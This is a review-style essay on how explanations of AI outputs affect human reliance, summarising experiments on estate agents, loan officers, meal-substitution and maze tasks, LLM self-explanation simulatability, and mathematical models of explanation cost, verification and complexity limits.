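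Agents who hadn't seen the charts expected to get 54% of their prices right and actually got 11%. Those who had seen them expected 44% and got 14%. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the drop in confidence was statistically significant. The charts reduced the average overestimate from 43 percentage points to 29.

The agents who saw the charts also handed more apartments over to the AI, 54% compared with 41%. The average error across all apartments, whether an agent or the AI priced them, fell from about €335,000 to €184,000. The error would have been about €114,000 if the AI had priced every apartment.

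The AI was so much better than the agents that almost any nudge towards using it would have reduced the error. But the agents also seem to have become better at choosing which apartments to leave to the AI. Their average error on the apartments they kept fell from about €478,000 to €290,000. They hadn't simply learned to price better from the charts, because no such improvement appeared when they had to choose before seeing the apartment's details.

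In a second experiment, 152 finance and insurance workers considered 30 loans, and for each one either predicted whether the borrower had repaid it or left the prediction to an AI. They expected the AI to be only slightly better than they were. Explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 63.2% to 66%, a much smaller gain than in the first experiment.

This experiment also measured people's confidence on each loan. Explanations lowered it on both hard and easy loans, but more on the hard ones. On loans that unaided people found hard, confidence fell from 67.5% to 61%, a helpful correction because unaided people got only 46% of them right. On easy loans, it fell from 69.8% to 66.2%, although unaided people got about 80% of those right. The change occurred mainly among people who said the AI's method differed from their own. The researchers didn't assign that difference at random,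 so it may not be the cause.

The charts raised the estate agents' trust in the AI by almost one point on a seven-point scale. This rise in trust accounted for about a third of the increase in how often they handed over a task, but not for their better choice of which tasks to hand over. The charts didn't help the agents predict what price the AI would give. An explanation can therefore improve people's decisions about when to use a system without helping them predict its output.

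### Predicting language models from their explanations

Users of a language model mostly have to go on the model's own account of its answer, because nobody can read its formula the way participants read the one for apartment prices. Users can ask whether that account helps them predict the model's next answer.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives an example. A user asks whether dolphins swim, and the model answers yes, because all aquatic animals swim. The user would expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled the user about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was true.

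The test needs a baseline, because people can often predict an answer without any explanation. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor therefore makes two attempts. It first sees the original question, the model's answer and the altered question, and then sees the same things plus an explanation. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the shares of correct predictions on the two attempts, the benefit of the explanation is

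$$A_2 - A_1$$

The paper uses this procedure to compare attributions put into words with the model's own written reasons. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also tests predictions before and after an explanation is shown, using both people and language models as predictors. Language models cost less than human participants, but people have limited working memory and may be unable to make the predictions that a model can make from a long explanation.

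An earlier paper, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), found that explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often led to wrong predictions about the models' other answers. Explanations that people found more plausible did not lead to better predictions. Those models are now several generations old, so the error rates are out of date, but the same gap between plausibility and usefulness appeared with attributions.

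Longer outputs are harder to test because nobody could predict their exact wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* therefore extends the test to what an output contains. For example, if a model explains that a news summary should include the key event, a reader can predict that its summary of an article about the 2024 Olympic opening ceremony will mention the ceremony. The paper found explanations more helpful for predicting news summaries than medical suggestions.

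Even a well-designed prediction test does not fully measure how well people understand a model. Someone who knows that starfish crawl can predict an accurate model's answer to a question about how starfish move without learning anything about the model. This strategy fails only when the model is wrong, so it works more often with more accurate models. Measuring the gain over a baseline corrects for prior knowledge, but a good average gain could still come entirely from cases where the model was right.

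People can also make correct predictions from a false explanation. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness. Suppose a risk model relies on applicants' postcodes, but its explanations cite their incomes. If the poorer applicants live in the same few postcodes, a loan officer who believes the explanations will predict most of the scores correctly. The officer would notice a problem only when a well-paid person from one of those postcodes applied.

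## Experiments on the time and effort of checking an explanation

A loan officer who understands an explanation may still not use it to catch a bad score, because that requires comparing the stated reasons with the application and deciding whether they are sound. Verification cost is the time and mental effort a person needs to check whether an output is right. Researchers broadly agree that people check too little, but they disagree about why, and their competing answers suggest different remedies.

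### Two accounts of why people don't check

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) use dual-process theory to explain why people seldom examine each explanation an AI gives. The theory holds that people have a fast, automatic way of thinking and a slow, effortful one, and mostly use the fast one. On this account, people habitually form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow its answers on that basis. An explanation can improve that impression regardless of its content. They propose interrupting this habit at the moment of decision.

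Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it, though not always consciously. In a simple version of this account, a person checks an answer when

$$(1-p)\,b > c$$

where $p$ is the chance they think the AI has of being right, $b$ is what they gain by catching and correcting an error, and $c$ is the verification cost. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes $c$ a good deal smaller.

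The two accounts overlap, since Buçinca and colleagues also think people avoid effort, but they lead to different predictions. If habit is the main cause, people will tend to ignore even an explanation that is easy to check unless something makes them stop and think. If the time and effort of checking are the main cause, making the check easier or the reward bigger should be enough to get people to check.

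### Making people think first

Buçinca and colleagues tested the habit account with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They had about ten options for each choice. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and four possible replacements, with the carbohydrate saved and flavour similarity for each.

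Two designs showed the explanation immediately, and one of these added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. The other three used cognitive forcing, which means making people think before they can rely on the advice. In one, participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they gave their own answer first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image.

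These are the results for the questions on which the AI was wrong:

| | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | did not see it |
| Got the whole answer right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Forcing helped, and the three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. But people who never saw the AI did best on these questions. When the whole answer was counted, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be due to chance.

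Forcing didn't improve overall accuracy either. People found the right ingredient 56% of the time with ordinary explanations and 57% with forcing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. Both groups would have done better by copying the AI every time.

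Buçinca and colleagues also report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and on average trusted and liked them slightly less, though not significantly so. The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation between trusting and liking a design more and doing worse on the questions where the AI was wrong. Doing worse could partly be the cause of the higher trust, because someone who misses the AI's errors has no reason to trust it less.

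The AI went wrong by failing to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so that ingredient was missing from its list. Comparing a short list with a photograph isn't much work, yet most people who saw the list from the start followed the wrong suggestion. This favours the habit account. Vasconcelos and colleagues reply that the explanation saved people no effort, because working through it takes about as much as judging the meal unaided.

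The format of such experiments may also inflate overreliance. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues found that overreliance rose over a series of 50 tasks as their 47 participants spent less time on each.

### Making the check cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes as the task because they could change the difficulty without changing anything else. Participants had to find the real exit among four. The easy mazes were 10 squares by 10, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in a pilot. The usual explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

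The five studies had 731 participants in total, with some participants' data reused across the first three. The table gives the differences in overreliance as coefficients from the studies' statistical models, with 95% intervals. A positive number means less overreliance with the second option in each comparison.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No explanation → highlighted path, easy mazes | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
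| 1 | The same, medium mazes | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1 | The same, hard mazes | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2 | Written directions → highlighted path, medium mazes | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| 2 | The same, hard mazes | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3 | No explanation → path that stops at the wall, hard mazes | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4 | 1 cent → 50 cents per correct answer, hard mazes | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
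| 4 | No explanation → highlighted path, hard mazes | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

These figures are most likely differences in log-odds (they are not percentage points), in which case the 1.74 for hard mazes means the odds of following a wrong suggestion were nearly six times higher without the path than with it.

The highlighted path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes. On an easy maze, people can find the exit about as quickly as they can check the path. On a hard maze, finding the exit is slow, but people can follow the highlighted path to see whether it crosses a wall.

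In the second study, some participants got the same route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which were harder to check because participants had to trace them through the maze square by square. The directions were as complete and accurate as the highlighted path, but people who had them relied on wrong suggestions more than people who had the path, and about as much as people with no explanation. This result counts against the strongest form of the habit account. If any explanation worked as a sign of competence, people with written directions should have overrelied more than people with no explanation.

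Vasconcelos and colleagues took care to keep trust out of their experiment. They called the AI's answers "suggestions", reminded participants that they could reject them, and began with practice rounds that showed them the AI making mistakes. Those precautions may have weakened the habit that Buçinca and colleagues describe, so the experiment isn't a decisive test.

The third study tested partial explanations. For 16 people, the highlighted path stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. They relied on wrong suggestions less than people with no explanation, but not clearly less than those who saw the full path. Leaving out the rest of the route didn't seem to hurt, because the remaining part showed the error. For another 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed the wall, and none of them followed a wrong suggestion. This shows that overreliance can fall to zero, but a program that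 can mark its own errors could also withdraw the wrong answer.

The fourth study varied the reward for a correct answer, paying either one cent or 50 cents per maze. If the AI is wrong one time in five, then by the inequality above a perfect check is worth at most a fifth of a cent per maze at the lower rate and ten cents at the higher rate. People followed fewer wrong suggestions at the higher rate, whether or not they saw the path.

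In the fifth study, participants chose between earning 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer for doing it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower amount after each choice to find where a person valued the two options equally. People gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more work. They gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path on a medium maze than on an easy one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

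The five studies are good evidence that effort and reward affect how much people check, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, where people seldom have both a flawless explanation and an error that anyone can see once they look. Vasconcelos and colleagues list both limits.

### People who like to think

Need for cognition is psychologists' term for how much someone enjoys mental effort. It is measured with a questionnaire and varies little over a person's life. Buçinca and colleagues split participants at the middle score. Among people with a high need for cognition, forcing cut the share who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that forcing mostly helps those who already do well, and could widen the gap between the two groups.

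The evidence for that is weak. Only one of the two drops was significant, but drops of 20 and 13 points are not very different, and both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29%, and from 9% to 26%). The evidence is stronger for the complete answer, where only the high scorers improved significantly.

People who scored high on enjoyment of thinking followed the AI's mistakes more often than low scorers did, because the low scorers made more mistakes of their own and so had fewer occasions to copy the AI's. The high scorers also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the low scorers had no clear preference. If a bank let its officers choose, the high scorers might be the most likely to turn forcing off, even though they gained most from it.

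With the mazes, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) made no clear difference to how much explanations helped on hard tasks. On medium tasks, an exploratory analysis suggested that the highlighted path helped people with a high need for cognition less than it helped others, perhaps because they were already checking. The pattern with meals was roughly the opposite, but the intervention there was forcing, which demands more effort, while a highlighted path saves effort.

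Thinking style may also affect what people want from an explanation. *Understanding Consumer Preferences* found that more deliberative people more strongly preferred specific, low-level features in explanations of loan decisions, but not of online advertising.

The respondents in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) judged what a hypothetical customer would want, so their answers are indirect evidence of their own preferences.

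### Two meanings of "hard"

A year after the maze studies, researchers in Munich reported what looks like the opposite result, that explanations helped on easy decisions but not on hard ones. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) had 200 people read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Participants saw an AI's answer, and about half also saw the words that had counted most for and against it, highlighted by LIME.

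Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI to help them. If $a$ is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

This measure is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the five answers are equally popular. One of the easiest biographies described a woman with a degree in elementary education who began her career at an elementary school. The AI called her a professor. One of the hardest described the founder of a centre that helps children with learning difficulties, partly through movement. The dataset labels her a teacher, but the AI called her a psychologist.

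The AI was wrong about 14 of the biographies. The coefficients that the researchers published imply the following shares of people choosing the AI's wrong answer:

| Biographies | Before seeing any AI | AI's answer only | AI's answer and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

Highlighting went from helpful to useless as difficulty rose, but this change was barely statistically significant ($p = 0.039$). The possible harm on the hardest biographies is no more than a trend. With three biographies at each end of the difficulty range, a few odd cases could also have shaped the result. On the hard ones, half the participants chose the same wrong answer before seeing the AI, so the AI's influence accounts for only part of the 74% and 77%.

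Zhang and colleagues point out that "hard" means different things in the two experiments. A hard maze takes a long time, but it has one clear solution, and anyone who sees a line crossing a wall knows the line is wrong. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one, but two answers both seem reasonable, and more reading doesn't settle which is right. The highlighted words show why the AI chose "psychologist", but someone who can't tell whether the woman is a psychologist has nothing to compare them with.

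Verification cost therefore explains the hard cases well. Highlighting the path made a slow check quick, but highlighting words didn't help people who had no way to check the answer. It explains the easy cases less well. People can tell at a glance that an elementary school teacher isn't a professor, so an explanation can do almost nothing to make that check easier. The highlighted words should have made no difference, just as the path made none on easy mazes. Zhang and colleagues had also expected no effect there.

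Habit may be the missing explanation. Showing people only the AI's answer raised the share of wrong choices on easy biographies from 4% to 21%, so some people were evidently accepting it without much thought. An odd highlighted word might have made a few of them look again. This is a guess, and testing it would require an experiment that varied both kinds of difficulty at once.

### What makes an explanation checkable

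*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) makes the most general version of the argument, which is that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the AI's answer. Its standard of success is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone.

Some arithmetic shows why verification could matter so much. Suppose an explanation lets a person tell perfectly whether the AI is right. The person accepts the right answers and solves the rest unaided. If the AI is right with probability $a$, and the person is right with probability $h$ on the cases that the AI gets wrong, their joint accuracy is

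$$a + (1-a)\,h$$

In an example from Fok and Weld, a person who can tell right answers from wrong ones improves from 80% to 82% accuracy with the help of an AI that is right only 10% of the time. If the person and the AI are each right 70% of the time, together they reach 91%. Without that ability, the person can do no better than follow whichever of the two is usually more accurate.

Fok and Weld compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions can take an enormous search to find but are quick to check. Most tasks that researchers use to test explanations are not like this. A list of feature weights shows a loan officer how the model reached its score, but the officer could confirm every item on it without learning whether the borrower will repay.

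Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In 24 of them, the explanation did not allow verification, and it never clearly produced complementary performance, in which the person and AI together do better than either alone. The team beat both in three of the 24, but it also did so without explanations. In the other five tests, the explanation allowed verification, and the team beat both the person and the AI every time. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they could see the results when they did so. The maze studies are better evidence because the researchers themselves varied the effort needed to verify an explanation.

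The theory has several qualifications:

- The kind of explanation doesn't settle whether it is checkable. A highlighted sentence stating that Einstein was born in Ulm is enough to verify his birthplace, if the source is reliable. Highlighted praise in a film review doesn't verify that the review is positive, because the critic may go on to pan the film.
- Some checks work in one direction only. A path through a wall shows that the path is wrong, but there may still be another way to the exit.
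- Feature attributions occasionally expose a fatal flaw, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. This is rare, since an AI can be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. Even when people do spot the flaw, they still have to solve the problem themselves.
- A partial explanation can be enough if it saves enough work. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of a maze path would still help. If the question were which of three exits is nearest, though, they expect that the path to one exit would not help, and that the paths to all three would. They did not test either prediction.

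Fok and Weld's argument implies that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a highlighted path through a maze leads to the exit, it doesn't matter whether the AI found the exit that way. They limit this claim to single decisions, and accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. They also exclude debugging and auditing, where the aim is to find out how the model works.

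The theory is discouraging for lending, because nobody can verify on the day of the decision that a borrower will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications with the same favourable score, where one borrower later repays and the other defaults. Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the loan officer was right to follow the first score and wrong to follow the second, although nothing distinguished the applications at the time. They would rather judge whether the officer relied on whichever was more likely to be right, the officer or the AI. That seems fairer to the officer, but it is harder to measure, because researchers must estimate how accurate each would be on similar cases.

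### Turning down a free explanation

In all these experiments, the researchers either showed people the explanation or offered it as help with the task. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied whether people want to see an explanation when it might complicate a decision. Participants, who numbered 2,512 according to Rand (2026) in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with real loans of $10,000 at stake. They considered pairs of unemployed applicants. In each pair, the AI gave one applicant a less than 10% chance of defaulting and the other a more than 90% chance. Participants could follow the AI and fund only the safer applicant, or override it and approve both loans.

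*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% of participants in Chan's experiment chose to see the risk predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation of them. The explanation was free. Participants' reluctance to see it depended on what they stood to lose, though some may just not have wanted to read it. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager than the others to see the prediction, but more likely to avoid the explanation. They were about 10 percentage points more likely than the others to skip it when the instructions hinted that it might involve race and gender.

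Participants had a reason to avoid the explanations. When explanations revealed that the AI had marked down applicants for being female or not white, participants were more likely to override it and approve both loans, which put a repayment bonus at risk. Those who never opened the explanation could follow the AI with a clear conscience. To test this, Chan replaced race and gender with an arbitrary detail for some participants; the plan in *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025) was to use odd and even phone numbers. The difference between the two pay schemes then almost disappeared. It also shrank when Chan presented the explanations as purely financial.

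This fits the cost-benefit account if people weigh discomfort as well as effort against the benefit of checking. It also suggests that higher stakes may not always make people check more. In the maze experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced overreliance, but there the explanation could only help them earn the money. Loan officers became less willing to look at the explanation when they were paid for repayment, because it could give them a reason to act against their own interest.

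A second experiment by Chan removed the moral conflict and found that people can still misjudge what an explanation is worth. Participants judged a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, perhaps because the applicant had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay for an explanation showing whether that gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was behind the label, participants now had reason to doubt the label. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan walked them through the reasoning. Participants may well have weighed costs against benefits, but they misjudged the benefit, and making the explanation cheaper or quicker to read would not have corrected that.

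## Mathematical models of explanation under limited time

People in experiments skim explanations, avoid them and misjudge their value. A mathematical model can leave out these behaviours, which lets researchers ask whether limited time would still cause problems for an honest explainer and a perfectly rational recipient.

### Explanation as a search for common ground

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) includes the example of a doctor who wants to know how a diagnostic system works. The system is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. An engineer who starts with the mathematics will probably confuse the doctor, but one who compares the trees to colleagues giving second opinions may succeed. The engineer knows what a second opinion is, but may not think of the comparison before the consultation ends.

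In this model, the explainer has $N_R$ concepts, one of which needs explaining. The explainee already knows $N_K$ of the others. At each step, the explainer tries one concept. If the explainee knows it, the explainer builds a chain from it to the target, the explainee accepts the chain however long it is, and both receive a benefit $B$. If not, the explainer tries another. Each attempt has a cost $c$, which is fixed here but can change over time in the full model.

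Most of the assumptions are generous. Both parties want the explanation to succeed, and neither lies, mishears or holds anything back. Every concept also connects directly to every other, so the explainer never gets stuck. The expected number of attempts is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

Suppose the explainer has 301 concepts and the explainee knows 10 of the 300 that could serve as a starting point. The explainer tries these 300 in random order. The 10 familiar concepts divide the 290 unfamiliar ones into 11 stretches, which average 26.4 concepts each. The first success comes just after the first stretch, so it takes about 27 attempts on average ($301/11 \approx 27.4$). Half of such explanations succeed within 20 attempts, but some take much longer.

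| Concepts in common, out of 300 | Expected attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 150.5 |
| 2 | 100.3 |
| 5 | 50.2 |
| 10 | 27.4 |
| 20 | 14.3 |
| 50 | 5.9 |

In Truong and colleagues' formula, the first few concepts of common knowledge save the most time. Going from one concept to two saves 50 attempts, while going from 10 to 11 saves about two. The formula has no threshold past which explanation becomes much easier, although they say there is one.

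They also conclude that greater expertise makes an AI system harder to explain, because a larger $N_R$ means a longer search. But the search gets much longer only if the explainer's knowledge grows much faster than the part the explainee shares. If the explainer has 601 concepts and shares 15 with the explainee, the expected number of attempts rises from 27.4 to 37.6. If they share 20, so that both numbers have roughly doubled, it rises only to 28.6. A language model's training text covers most of what any one user knows, along with much that the user doesn't.

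### When to give up

Neither party knows $N_K$, and each failure is a sign that it may be small. Suppose the explainee starts with a uniform prior, treating every number from 0 to 300 as equally likely. The average is 150, so the first attempt seems to have a one in two chance of succeeding.

If that attempt fails, large values of $N_K$ become less plausible, because a failure was less likely if they were true. The explainee's estimate drops to $(N_R - 2)/3$, or about 99.7 of the remaining 299 concepts, which makes the next attempt a one in three chance. After another failure it is one in four. In general, the estimated chance that attempt $t$ succeeds is

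$$\frac{1}{t+1}$$

The paper gives a slightly different estimate after one failure (99.3 in this example), which doesn't follow from its own update rule. The error is too small to affect the conclusion.

Another attempt is worth making if $B/(t+1)$ exceeds $c$. If the benefit is ten times the cost of an attempt, the first eight attempts are worth making, the ninth breaks even, and the chance of success keeps falling after that. When the two parties have 10 concepts in common, all eight attempts fail about 76% of the time, so a rational explainee will usually give up even though common ground exists.

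In this example, though, giving up isn't much of a loss. Finding the common ground takes 27 attempts on average and is worth only ten, so an explainee who knew the true number would never have started. The uniform prior made this explainee far too hopeful, since it implied an eight-in-nine chance of success within eight attempts.

The problem is clearer when the benefit is larger. If success is worth 40 attempts, an explainee who knew the true number would keep going until the explanation worked. One with a uniform prior stops after 38 failures, which happens about 25% of the time. At that point success is only 24 more attempts away on average, but the explainee cannot know this.

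Someone with a firmer idea of $N_K$ behaves differently. If the explainee is certain that exactly 10 of the 300 concepts are familiar, a failure only removes a wrong candidate, and the chance of success rises from 10/300 to 10/299. More generally, the chance rises after the first failure if

$$\frac{v}{m} < 1 - \frac{m}{N_R - 1}$$

where $m$ is the average of the explainee's initial beliefs about $N_K$ and $v$ is their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. Truong and colleagues simulated an explainer with 300 concepts and an explainee who expected to know 10. When the variance was half the average, the expected benefit of another attempt rose at first and fell later. When the variance was equal to the average or larger, it fell from the start.

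They conclude that confidence in having common ground helps people persist until an explanation works. This is true, but the same confidence also keeps people trying when no explanation will work.

### Asking questions, and what failure justifies

Truong and colleagues describe their fully connected network as the best case, since real knowledge is patchier and an explainer could follow a line of thought into a dead end. In one respect it is closer to a worst case, because the explainer picks concepts at random, which an engineer explaining something to a doctor would not do.

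Suppose the 300 concepts fall into 30 topics of ten, and the explainee knows only one topic. The explainer can identify that topic with at most five yes-or-no questions, each ruling out about half the remaining topics. The first concept they then try will work, so they need at most six steps, compared with 27 on average for a blind search. Real people answer such questions less reliably, and their knowledge is less neatly divided into topics. Still, much of the difficulty in the model arises because the explainer learns only that the last attempt failed, whereas some AI explainers can adapt to the explainee.

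The model also has no variable for whether the AI is right. An explanation succeeds when it connects a claim to something the explainee already accepts, and a fluent system can do that for a false claim. Truong and colleagues warn that a language model could win people's trust with facile explanations and so lead them to ask for fewer explanations later.

That leaves a gap between the model and the paper's title. When an explanation fails, the explainee can trust the output, reject it, check it some other way or put off the decision, and nothing in the mathematics favours trust. Truong and colleagues suggest that AI systems should earn trust through verified track records in particular fields, much as calculators have. This advice is sensible, but it does not follow from the model, and philosophers disagree about whether trust can replace explanation at all.

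### Choosing how hard to think

In the search model, the person only decides when to stop listening. *Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, models the next step, in which someone who has an AI's answer and an explanation must decide how much thought to give the case.

In the loan officer example, the AI's answer for each applicant is either sound, and therefore right, or unsound, and therefore no better than a coin toss. The explanation gives the officer a clue about which it is, but no direct information about the applicant. The explanation's quality, $\xi$, is the probability that the clue is correct, from 1/2 for a black box (the clue is worthless) to 1 for a full explanation.

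The officer combines the AI's answer, the clue and the usual repayment rate into a starting belief, and can then study the file to become more certain. Thinking has a cost. Boyacı and colleagues take their measure of it from rational inattention, a theory in economics that *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) also uses. If $q$ is the officer's probability that the applicant will repay, their uncertainty is the entropy

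$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

Entropy is greatest when $q$ is 50% and zero when the officer is certain. The penalty for thinking is the expected fall in entropy multiplied by $\lambda$, and $\lambda$ is higher when the case is complicated or the officer is rushed.

If a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy is to study the file until the probability of being right reaches

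$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda} + 1}$$

and then decide. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that is 88%. An officer who starts out more certain than this doesn't open the file at all.

The stopping point depends on how much effort thinking takes, not on where the officer starts. A weak explanation gives the officer a slightly better start, but they still stop at 88%, so they save a little effort and are no more accurate. A strong explanation can take them past 88% before they look at anything. They then follow the AI immediately, and because those decisions are more than 88% accurate, average accuracy rises.

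The table shows the formulas' results when 65% of applicants repay, the AI is sound half the time and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Overreliance here is the share of all decisions that are wrong and agree with the AI, and underreliance is the share that are wrong and go against it.

| | Correct decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance | Effort (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 88.1% | – | – | 100 |
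| AI without explanation ($\xi = 0.5$) | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 58 |
| Weak explanation ($\xi = 0.55$) | 88.1% | 9.9% | 2.0% | 57 |
| Better explanation ($\xi = 0.75$) | 89.5% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 55 |
| Full explanation ($\xi = 1$) | 94.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 50 |

Without an explanation, the AI cuts the officer's thinking by nearly half but doesn't make them any more accurate. Accuracy starts to improve only when the explanation correctly indicates, in roughly 60% of cases, whether the AI is sound.

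Full explanations cut overreliance by more than two thirds but raise underreliance. When the officer learns that an answer is unsound, they ignore it and judge the case themselves, and sometimes they get it wrong when the answer was correct by chance.

More surprisingly, a good explanation can make people work harder. Suppose applicants are equally likely to repay or default, the AI is sound in only a fifth of cases, and the officer is so rushed ($\lambda = 2$) that they stop checking once they are 62% certain. An unexplained answer leaves them 60% certain, so they barely look at the file. With full explanations, they learn in four cases out of five that the AI is guessing, so they are back at 50% and have to think longer to reach 62%. Their accuracy rises from 62% to 70%, but their average effort more than doubles.

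In the model, people are still better off, because the extra accuracy is worth more than the effort. But a manager who introduced explanations to save time would be disappointed. *Beyond the Black Box* notes in its abstract that the extra burden arises when people are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the AI, which is when they most need explanations.

### How far to believe the attention model

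Some of the predictions fit the experiments. One is that explanations matter more when a task is harder, as they did in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, which Boyacı and colleagues use to illustrate their model. Another is that if most explanations are weak, their average effect on accuracy will be near zero. The meta-analyses found this, but many other theories would also account for it.

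The prediction that weak explanations don't affect reliance fits the evidence less well. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, one with 264 people finding shortest paths and one with 210 correcting spelling and grammar, in which partial explanations reduced overreliance. These explanations were meant to make people engage with the task. The model leaves out that effect because it assumes the officer already thinks exactly as much as is worthwhile, so prompting them to think more can't improve their decisions. But a partial explanation in an experiment may be informative enough to count as a strong one in the model, so these results don't clearly refute the prediction.

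A bigger problem is that the officer in the model knows how often the AI is sound and how reliable its explanations are, which real recipients often don't. Suppose the officer in the table believes the explanations are perfect when they are worthless. Half the time, the explanation indicates that the AI is sound, rightly or wrongly, and the officer follows an answer that is right 75% of the time. Otherwise they study the file and are right 88% of the time. Their overall accuracy is about 82%, which is worse than with no AI. This is much closer to what happened in experiments where explanations persuaded people without informing them.

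*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) argues that when an explanation doesn't directly state how likely the AI is to be right, a rational person can benefit from it only if they already know something about how the explanation relates to the truth. Otherwise they have no grounds for judging either the answer or the explanation.

The model also assumes that people value information correctly, whereas Chan's participants offered less for an explanation just when it had become more useful.

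Boyacı and colleagues also relax the basic model's assumption that explanations take no effort to read. If reading does take effort, the officer should ignore an explanation unless it reduces their uncertainty with less effort than studying the file would. This is the argument about verification effort in mathematical form, and it explains why people might not read a list of written directions through a maze.

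They also consider systems that become less accurate when their designers make them explainable. If sound answers are then wrong one time in ten, full explanations bring the officer in the table to only 90% instead of 94%, which removes most of the benefit.

### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

So far, a full explanation has meant one that perfectly reveals whether the AI is sound. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) considers a more demanding kind, a simplified copy of the model that predicts the original's outputs. LIME's straight-line approximations are copies of this kind, though they are meant to match the model only near one case.

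Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that does a given job. Call the model $f$, the explanation $g$ and their complexities $K(f)$ and $K(g)$. Rao's central theorem is that if

$$K(g) < K(f) - c$$

for some constant $c$, then $g$ and $f$ give different outputs for at least one input.

The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation matched the model on every input, then the shortest program for the explanation would also be a program for the model. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is impossible.

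The theorem is correct and applies to every explanation method, current or future. But it establishes very little, because it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. It guarantees a disagreement on only one input, and the disagreement can be tiny. For example, a risk model could apply a simple formula and then scramble the sixth decimal place of each score using a huge table of random digits. Its shortest program would be enormous because it would have to contain the table. Yet the simple formula alone would predict every score almost perfectly, and the difference would not matter to a loan officer.

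Rao's best-known conclusion is that no system of regulation can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can understand and negligible explanation error all at once. The proof relies on the claim that the error must become significant as the model gets more complex. Rao's theorems don't establish that claim, and the scrambled decimal shows that it isn't always true.

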